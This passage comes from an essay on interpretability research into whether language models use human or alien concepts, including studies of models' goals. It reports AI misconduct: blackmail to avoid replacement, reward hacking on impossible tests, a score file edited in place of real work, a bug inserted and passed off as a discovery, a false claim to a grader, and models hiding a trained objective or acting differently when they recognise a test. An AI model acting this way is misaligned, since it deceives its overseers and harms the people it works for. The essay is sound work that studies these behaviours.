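I think the neurons complicate that explanation. One of the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B multiplies two inputs. On questions about hours, the first input responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. This neuron closely resembles a lookup entry, but it is part of the model itself. So the lookup table may partly reflect how models add, while the dials describe the combined effect of all the entries.

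Other graphs show rougher methods. Researchers traced how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. Some latents promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless here. To find a rhyme for "bent", models used latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as one for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model really combines such crude rules or only appears to because of feature splitting in the transcoder.

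Attribution graphs often fail to explain what a model does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried on a model released in 2024. This doesn't mean that the other three quarters involve alien procedures, because the method itself has limits. In its basic form it takes attention as given, so it can't explain why the model draws information from one token rather than another.

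Error nodes are another obstacle. Suppose a latent promoting "Austin" gets 3 units of input from "Texas", 1 from "Dallas" and 4 from error nodes. Half of its input then has no label and no traceable cause. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are often so common that researchers can't trace the important steps. In those cases, researchers can't tell whether the missing steps are familiar or alien.

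Even a perfect graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Researchers found the dials by comparing activations across many numbers.

### Deciding where to end a line

In some texts, such as old emails and court rulings, each line breaks before it reaches a fixed number of characters. To predict these breaks, a language model has to track how full the line is. It receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths marked, so it can't see the margin as a typist can.

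*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when a line should end. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model starts a new line.

The model first estimates how many characters it has used. Several attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, roughly count the tokens since the last line break, multiply by an average of about four characters per token, and correct for long or short tokens. The resulting count lies on a twisting curve that mostly fits within six dimensions. This curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 different counts clearly apart, and a separate perpendicular direction for each count,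 which would take 150 dimensions.

Other attention heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Each head rotates the curves that represent these two quantities so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width. One head alone can't distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, but several heads with different offsets can. The model stores the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

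A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, divided the curve among ten latents. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and two were active at once for most counts. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges with crosscoders of different sizes. This is some evidence, at least in this case, against the worry that larger dictionaries use ever more latents for curved structures.

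The latents were still hard to understand from example texts. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that were vaguely about line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text wrapped to known widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found similar latents in open models, and reports that automatic labels often miss the latents' role in counting. A search for alien concepts might have picked out these latents, even though they track a familiar concept, position on a line.

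Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve. Replacing the count with one from a shorter or longer line changed whether the model started a new line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where a line break came next. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) followed a small model through training and found that the curve appeared just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Before that, removing the dimensions that later held the curve had no effect.

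### Would a complete list of features explain a model?

The strong feature hypothesis assumes that everything a model represents has its own direction, and that people can understand each direction on its own. If so, a complete list of features would fully explain the model. There is plenty of evidence that *many* features are directions, but it doesn't establish the strong hypothesis.

One reason to doubt it is that a latent may track internal bookkeeping. When a program repeats a step ten times, a counter value of 7 may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output, and then nobody could work out what the 7 means by comparing texts.

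A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. AlphaZero, the chess program described earlier, may prefer one move to another because it has searched through a huge number of continuations. The preference is easy to find, but the program may have no variable that represents the reason for it. This example applies only partly to language models, because AlphaZero's search is a separate program around its neural network. Still, a network could follow a rule through the combined effect of many small tendencies without having a latent for the rule.

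A list of latents can also be complete without explaining much. For example, 10,000 latents, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, could account for every sum Kantamneni and Tegmark studied without showing how the model adds. Similarly, a man with perfect memory in a Jorge Luis Borges story gives every number its own unrelated name and can't see that this defeats the purpose of a number system.

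Any such list also depends on the kind of sparse autoencoder used. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every kind assumes something about how a model arranges its concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, while TopK assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions. In tests on artificial data and real activations, sparse autoencoders missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions.

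I think the best reply is Gurnee and colleagues' argument that latents and curves are two descriptions of the same thing. Apart from reconstruction error, the ten latents and their connections accurately describe how Haiku uses the character count, but the description is needlessly complicated. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty a "complexity tax", which people can reduce by finding the curve. The latents were also essential to the discovery. The researchers first tried to do without them, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

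This is a good answer to the Borges example, since a long list can be a first step towards a shorter explanation. But the answer relies on the connections between latents as well as the latents themselves, so it doesn't rescue the strong hypothesis. Two models could have the same list of features and use them differently. Even if people could name every latent, the model might combine them by an unfamiliar or alien procedure.

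### Could a mathematician call these methods alien?

Mathematicians could object that none of this is alien. Adding angles is school trigonometry, and each wheel of an old mileage counter is a dial that repeats every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal digits are also a kind of helix, because the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the last two every 100.

The objection succeeds for these three cases, because people can describe the methods and use the descriptions to predict new behaviour. For example, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some attention heads involved in counting also respond to "@@", a marker in records of changes to computer code. They inserted it into the "aluminum" example to test whether it would divert those heads' attention. It did, and the prediction of a line break was disrupted. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate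 effect.

Mathematicians could not have described the methods at once, however. The explanation of months as rotation around a circle looked convincing in 2024, and the corrected account of Llama 3.1 8B came two years later.

These cases are also a biased sample. Researchers found the dials by comparing activations for numbers they already knew, and found the character curve by sorting activations according to a count they could calculate. They can't sort activations by a quantity they have no concept of. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is straightforward for known continuous quantities but difficult for more complex concepts, and they relied on latents alone for the parts of the task that involve meaning. The successes show that some strange-looking methods have simple explanations, but they are much weaker evidence about the methods that nobody has explained.

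A model could use an alien procedure even when the inputs and outputs are familiar. Suppose the shortest accurate explanation of how a model judges whether an apology is sincere involved thousands of neurons, with no pattern among them that people could learn. People could run the calculation on a computer and check every answer, but they couldn't predict a new one without running it. Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is much easier to understand, because 28 neurons perform most of the computation in the crucial layer and a few periodic patterns describe what they do.

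## How much internal activity can be put into words

Sparse autoencoders split an activation into parts, which people then try to name. Another way to test how alien a model's concepts are is to translate an activation into ordinary language and measure how much of the activation the translation preserves. Anthropic published two methods of this kind in 2026, and their main figures look incompatible. With one method, a written description is enough to reconstruct 60–80% of the variance in a model's activations, while with the other, the directions most closely tied to words never account for more than 10%.

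### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do the translating. Both members of a pair start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training works like this:

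1. Researchers take an activation h from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and rescale it to length 1.
2. They put it into the verbalizer's prompt where the vector for a token would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description. It passes the text through its copy of the model's layers, up to the layer that h came from, and outputs a guess, ĥ.
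4. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared length of the difference. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make better guesses and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good ones.

The verbalizer produced nonsense at first because it had never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write short notes on what a language model would be keeping track of at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these notes from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the notes. After this initial training, a verbalizer and reconstructor together typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training on reconstruction raised this to 60–80% for the three Claude models they studied, the newest of which was Opus 4.6.

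The sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so the two methods score in the same range, though on different models. But the scores don't mean the same thing, because a sparse autoencoder can rebuild an activation from latents that nobody can name, while the newer method has to pass everything through text. That seems to make the newer result much stronger evidence of human concepts, if the text means what it appears to mean.

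### Private codes and false details

The training loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. Two copies of one model could develop a code in which a string of gibberish stood for a particular activation. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while the variance explained went up. Only the warm start and a penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's starting behaviour keep the text in ordinary English.

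Readable text could also contain a hidden code, for example in the order of the points or the choice between two synonyms. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, and the drop in quality didn't grow as training went on. A code that depended on exact English wording would not have survived translation, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. The researchers still expect that enough training would produce hidden codes, and the writing got steadily worse even in their own runs.

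The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The researchers trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

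Those checks work for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself, but testing a claim about what the model is planning requires an intervention. Opus 4.6 received a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and at the line break the description mentioned a rabbit, the upcoming rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The second line then tended to end in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the change worked cleanly only about half the time. This suggests that at least some words in a description correspond to something the model uses.

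The descriptions also generally agreed with the latents active on the same tokens, but they were often more specific, which makes agreement hard to measure. A natural language autoencoder describes what an activation contains, not its geometry or the calculation that produced it, so it would not have revealed the dials that models use for addition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry about information that a model can use but can't put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for some behaviour, might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The trigger could still be an ordinary phrase, so the model's inability to describe it would make it opaque but not alien.

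### The Jacobian lens

The method that produced the 10% figure starts from the words a model might say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) consider the effect of moving an activation very slightly in some direction. The change passes through the remaining layers and makes some words a little more likely, both at that token and at later ones. In a single text, the effect depends on how the model is using the information there, so they average over 1,000 texts to find what the direction generally makes the model more likely to say.

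In symbols, for each layer ℓ they compute

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same or a later token t′, and the average covers many texts and pairs of positions. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by J, and then by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for each token, to produce a ranked list of words. It also assigns every token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer.

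Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider", a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component with an equal amount of the ant direction changed the answer to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, such a swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

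A vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so adding enough word directions together could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding a small number of word directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. They chose 25 because, in a typical middle-layer activation, further word directions improved the reconstruction no more than random directions did. These 25 or so directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

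Twenty-five words may express fewer than 25 ideas. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues note that many of the words are redundant and may describe aspects of one object or scene. After reading "shark", for instance, the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. When it read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

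### A small share of variance with a large effect

The J-space is small but has a disproportionate effect on what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation after a request such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into one part made of word directions and a remainder, and scaled the two to the same size. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and used only one of the two parts to swap that sport for another. A swap counted as a success if the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers.

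A similar test used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as the one about the spider. Success in this test meant that the new answer came first.

| Part of the vector | Share of variance (naming a concept) | Successful swaps | Share of variance (middle step) | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% | 10–15% | 61% |
| Outside the J-space | About 93% | 5% | 85–90% | 28% |

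Even the small effect of the part outside the J-space worked mostly through the J-space. When the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the 5% fell to zero and the 28% fell to 6%.

The naming result is less surprising than it looks because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The reasoning result is more informative because the direction that would make the model output "spider" is the one its later layers use to look up the number of legs, even though the model never outputs the word.

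A model can still do much of what it normally does without these directions. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Even when the range was at its largest, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, pick the odd one out and copy the answer to a question from a passage. But its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on mathematical word problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

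A model can use the same information for both kinds of task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must therefore also represent the language outside the J-space and use that representation for writing.

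The character count that models use to decide where to break a line behaves similarly. While Sonnet 4.5 was only wrapping lines, no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same change had no effect on where the model broke lines. So information outside the J-space may still be possible to put into words, and the model can bring it in when a question requires it.

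The other 90% of the variance is therefore not all alien. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the latents of a sparse autoencoder and found that only a small fraction of latents lined up with it. The rest were dominated by low-level syntax and bookkeeping. People have concepts for parts of speech and positions in a line, even if they don't consciously think about them while writing. But some of these latents may be exceptions, and the comparison depends on uncertain judgments about what each latent represents.

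### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to connect them. More abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some lists of words. They don't know whether these lists come from noise, from concepts that lack a one-token name, or from meaningful content that they fail to recognise. An alien concept would presumably appear among such lists, if it appeared at all, mixed with a lot of noise.

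Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B for his part of the commentary. He considers the core claims replicated, but his results were less consistent than Anthropic's. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. In the experiment on multi-step facts, directly swapping in the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the experiment gave little evidence that the model uses the middle step.

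The same replication showed how much the lens's output depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, the lens listed tokens that translate as "what does this mean" and "this sentence". For one such sentence, "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised the pun, but after the researchers pushed activations away from those tokens' directions, it praised the egg's nutritional value. These are preliminary results on selected prompts, and removing the directions instead of pushing against them had little effect. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent the same idea, but that a lens limited to single tokens can't show it. If so, a state that the lens can't read might still represent a familiar idea, such as "this sentence needs interpreting".

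In October 2026, Anthropic described a successor to the lens, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group and discards groups that give poor results. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Faults in the original lens may therefore explain some of the lists that researchers couldn't read.

### Why 60–80% and 10% are compatible

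The two figures measure different things. The J-space figure is the share of an activation that lies along a few directions, each tied to one word. The figure for natural language autoencoders measures how accurately a large neural network can rebuild an activation from hundreds of words.

Part of the difference may arise because a paragraph can express relationships and multi-word concepts that a list of tokens can't. But the reconstructor probably also supplies a lot of information that the description leaves out, since it starts as a copy of the model under study, with the same weights that produced the original activation.

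Suppose a description mentions a formal history of a Korean dynasty and a half-finished proper name. From that text, the reconstructor could produce the activity typical of such a passage, including grammatical details and bookkeeping that aren't in the description. Similarly, a pianist who knows a sonata can play thousands of notes after reading only its title.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but several of their findings fit it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the notes for the warm start from the text, without access to any activations, and training on those notes was enough to explain 30–40% of the variance. The finished verbalizer sometimes quotes the original text word for word. False claims on the right subject also help the reconstruction more than irrelevant ones, which would be expected if reconstruction depended mainly on information about the kind of text.

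Other findings suggest that the descriptions contain more than a summary of the text. The later training raised the variance explained well above the warm-start level, and the descriptions became better at revealing things the text only implied, such as a user's occupation. However, in one test of how well they classified known properties, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. A more direct test would look for latents that are active in both the original and the rebuilt activation but not mentioned in the description. Many such latents would mean that the reconstructor was filling in structure that the description didn't name.

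If this explanation is right, the 60–80% figure doesn't measure how much of a model's contents people have put into words. It could even include alien concepts. For example, a model might track a distinction that people lack and that usually applies to legal threats written in verse. A description that mentioned the threat and the verse might lead the reconstructor to recreate the alien component along with everything else. The reconstruction would be good, but people could read the description without learning that the distinction existed.

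The missing 20–40% is also a poor estimate of how much is alien, because a description of under 500 tokens can't contain every detail of a long text, and some of the error must come from imperfect training. But the result does show that a readable description of the situation determines much of a model's internal state. That would be surprising if most of the state depended on features of text that people couldn't describe even indirectly.

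### New words for learned concepts

If human vocabulary is too small, researchers can add to it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They left the model's existing weights unchanged and trained only the vector for each new word. For one word, they collected questions followed by the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and paired each with a one-sentence reply. Training adjusted the word's vector until the model gave one-sentence replies.

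They then asked the model what the word meant. The model could often produce a definition, even though its training examples contained only questions and answers, with no definitions. To check a definition, the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% means the model's normal behaviour and 100% means the behaviour in the training examples.

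| What the examples had in common | New word | Model's own description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the descriptions did nearly as well as the words (83% against 92%). The description that did worst relative to its word was for using "like" a lot. The model had learned this habit perfectly, and it is easy to explain in one sentence, but the model's description captured only a third of the effect. A model's failure to describe something it has learned is therefore weak evidence that the thing is alien.

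When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained on one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They thought this was a mistake until they asked for "a lack answer" and Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it gave little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and much larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they seem unrelated to a human reader but have similar effects on models.

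*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of this research, presents it as a way to learn about the "alien concepts" that models derive from data. It adds that "lack" captured the clipped tone of the new word better than explicitly asking for a single sentence did. Machine-only synonyms look like good candidates for alien concepts because they have a measurable effect, at least one works in two models, and people wouldn't have predicted them.

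The concept in this case is brevity, perhaps with some curtness, and people understand both. By the definition used here, a machine-only synonym is an unfamiliar label for a concept people already understand. English speakers can learn that "lack" makes these models terse as easily as they can learn a piece of slang. The connection isn't very mysterious, since a short answer lacks most of what a long one contains, and a person who received the same odd request might also guess that something should be left out.

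Another of their experiments, which comes closer to an alien concept, trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable. Anyone can state that definition, but people may not be able to tell from reading two answers which one Gemini would prefer. Showing Gemma a few examples in the prompt generally failed to teach it the concept, whereas training a word worked. If people studied many examples with feedback and still couldn't sort new ones, the concept would meet one important condition for being alien. Even then, it might combine familiar preferences about tone, length and layout in proportions too complicated for people to learn from examples.

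The method is also poorly suited to finding concepts the model already has, because in each experiment researchers picked a property first and then taught the model a word for it. They could instead start from a latent with reproducible effects and no good label, and train a word on answers produced while that latent was strongly active. If the model's description of the word reproduced the effect but people couldn't use the description to predict new cases, the word would be a better candidate for an alien concept than "lack". Hewitt cautions in a summary of the work that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned and when they can't.

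### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break models into understandable components and describe how these work together to produce behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a move towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team now favours turning internal activity into text, because it judges that this is proving practical while a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring of models on tools that do this, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

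Newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes reading what a model writes less useful. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems with measurable practical results.

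Cammarata concludes from Goodfire's work on neurons that the outlook for explaining a model's mechanisms is much better than researchers had feared, and expects faster progress from studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running many experiments.

Neither position depends on whether models have alien concepts. Complete explanation could be out of reach because a model has too many familiar parts for anyone to follow, and translation could be useful even if it left out something important. But a verbalizer can only produce words, so given an activation that contained an alien concept, it would probably describe the nearest familiar one, and the description would read like any other. To catch such a case, researchers would have to find the part of the activation that can't be reconstructed from the description and test whether changing that part alters the model's behaviour.

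## Whether a model's goals are made of human concepts

Labeling an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar word would mislead people most if the concept were part of the model's goals. Most named latents concern what a text is about. A model could represent bridges, sarcasm and plural nouns much as people do and still pursue a goal that no person would. Evidence about goals therefore has to come from the representations that guide a model's choices.

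### What counts as a goal-relevant representation

A goal-relevant representation tracks what the model is trying to bring about, and altering it changes what the model chooses. "Trying" here means that the model acts differently in different circumstances, in ways that lead to the same outcome, whether or not it has wishes.

The destination stored in a satnav is a simple example of a goal. Changing it from Leeds to York sends the car to York. If the satnav instead receives a report of a closed road, it changes the route but not the goal, and the car still goes to Leeds. A trait or mood can also affect choices without being a goal, as when a nervous driver and a reckless one take different roads to York.

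A latent that is active on text about goals may be unrelated to the model's own goals. When a model summarises a novel about revenge, latents for revenge will be active, but the model is only trying to produce a summary. Steering doesn't show what the model's goals are either, because strengthening a revenge latent would probably make the output more vengeful whatever the model was doing. Better evidence would be a representation that stays the same when the model has to change its methods, and that makes the model pursue a different outcome when researchers alter it. The published studies each meet only part of this standard.

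### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoder latents among other tools.

The objective was to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases while hiding this. Its developers reported that it also acted on the other five, which it had only read about. That suggests the model had a single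 aim, getting high scores, rather than 47 separate habits.

When AI agents later repeated the audit, they could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, but not with one trained without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a similar result with a sparse autoencoder trained on general text. Their agents found latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

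Written descriptions of activations did better. In a typical success, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The verbalizer's training text didn't include the invented documents either, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from them. The choice of layer also mattered, since verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

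We can learn little from this result about the goals models acquire in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the human concepts themselves when they wrote the objective in English and taught it through documents.

In a smaller experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a preference they had not trained into the model. When asked for a number, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd one. When they added a line of code to its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward, it nearly always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. They then took descriptions of the activation at one token of that code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers more common, with a larger effect than steering with a random vector.

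The edit changed which numbers the model treated as rewarded, and its choices changed as we would expect if it favoured reward. This is good evidence that a familiar concept guided the choice, although the behaviour was brittle and choosing a number is a very small task.

### Characters behind emergent misalignment

Models can also become malicious when nobody has trained them to be. If developers train a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, it may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

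Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the cause among 2.1 million latents:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training.
2. They measured each latent's average activity on 44 test questions before and after training on bad answers, and kept about 1,000 latents whose activity had risen.
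3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten were active.

The latent with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several others concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues interpret these latents as characters that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text and that the bad answers strengthened. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other latents had become less active, and that reactivating some of them made the misaligned models behave well again.

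The objection that researchers find human concepts because they look for them is weaker here than usual. Wang and colleagues chose latents for the final step by their activity and effects, regardless of what they represented, so a latent with no human name could have been included. One of the ten came close, since its best available label was miscellaneous fiction. But they measured the effects with a human definition of misalignment, which covers malice and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They would have missed a latent that changed GPT-4o's choices in a way the definition leaves out.

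A persona makes some goals more likely, but it isn't itself a goal. The villain latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. No retrained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have only a limited understanding of how the latents produce behaviour. Their case was also fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could trigger it reliably, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training.

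### Desperation, calm and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied another influence on a model's choices. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion without using a sparse autoencoder.

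To test whether these directions affect preferences, researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each of the 64 activities a chess-style rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

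They also used a test in which the model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's emails. It learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model attempted blackmail.

| Change to the model's activations | Blackmail attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
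| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

These figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the test so readily that it never attempted blackmail. Desperation had a similar effect on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example, the model cheated when steered towards desperation, but its text showed no sign of emotion.

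Someone with a good understanding of human emotions could have predicted most of these results, so they are good evidence that familiar concepts shape what a model does under pressure. Desperation made blackmail more likely in a scenario where the assistant already had something to lose, but desperation is not a goal, and it doesn't explain why avoiding replacement mattered in the first place. Sofroniew and colleagues also started with a list of human emotion words, so they could not have found a state with a similar influence that people have no word for.

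### Words that appear before the model acts

The Jacobian lens needs no list of emotions or traits, but it is limited to single tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the lens to Sonnet 4.5 during a version of the blackmail test. Before the model had output anything, the lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as the model read that it would be shut down. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

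Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so "leverage" was not evidence of an intention. Anyone who read those emails in a thriller would also think of blackmail. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The model now wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It had therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

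Some other cases look more like intentions. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as the model made that decision, and "fake" before the model had written any word to do with deception. In another test, Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that earned them, and the lens listed "manipulation". During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code claiming it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text descriptions portrayed that line as a way to mislead a grader.

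Nobody intended these aims, so they are better evidence about ordinary training than those of two models that researchers deliberately misaligned. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" in the model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in the one trained to write malicious code.

Both methods can produce only words, so neither could have identified a goal as alien. The lens could also miss a goal made of human concepts, and the researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not depend on the directions the lens reads.

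### The character and whatever plays it

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of why a model's motives would be so familiar. To predict text, a model has to represent the people and characters in it, including their beliefs and desires. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. If this is right, understanding a model's goals means understanding the goals of a character built from human writing.

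The theory explains why training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, but not if the user's request asks for insecure code. Someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes insecure code on request may only be helping. The theory also explains why Claude Opus 4, when researchers started its reply with half a sentence about its secret goal, completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged that goal.

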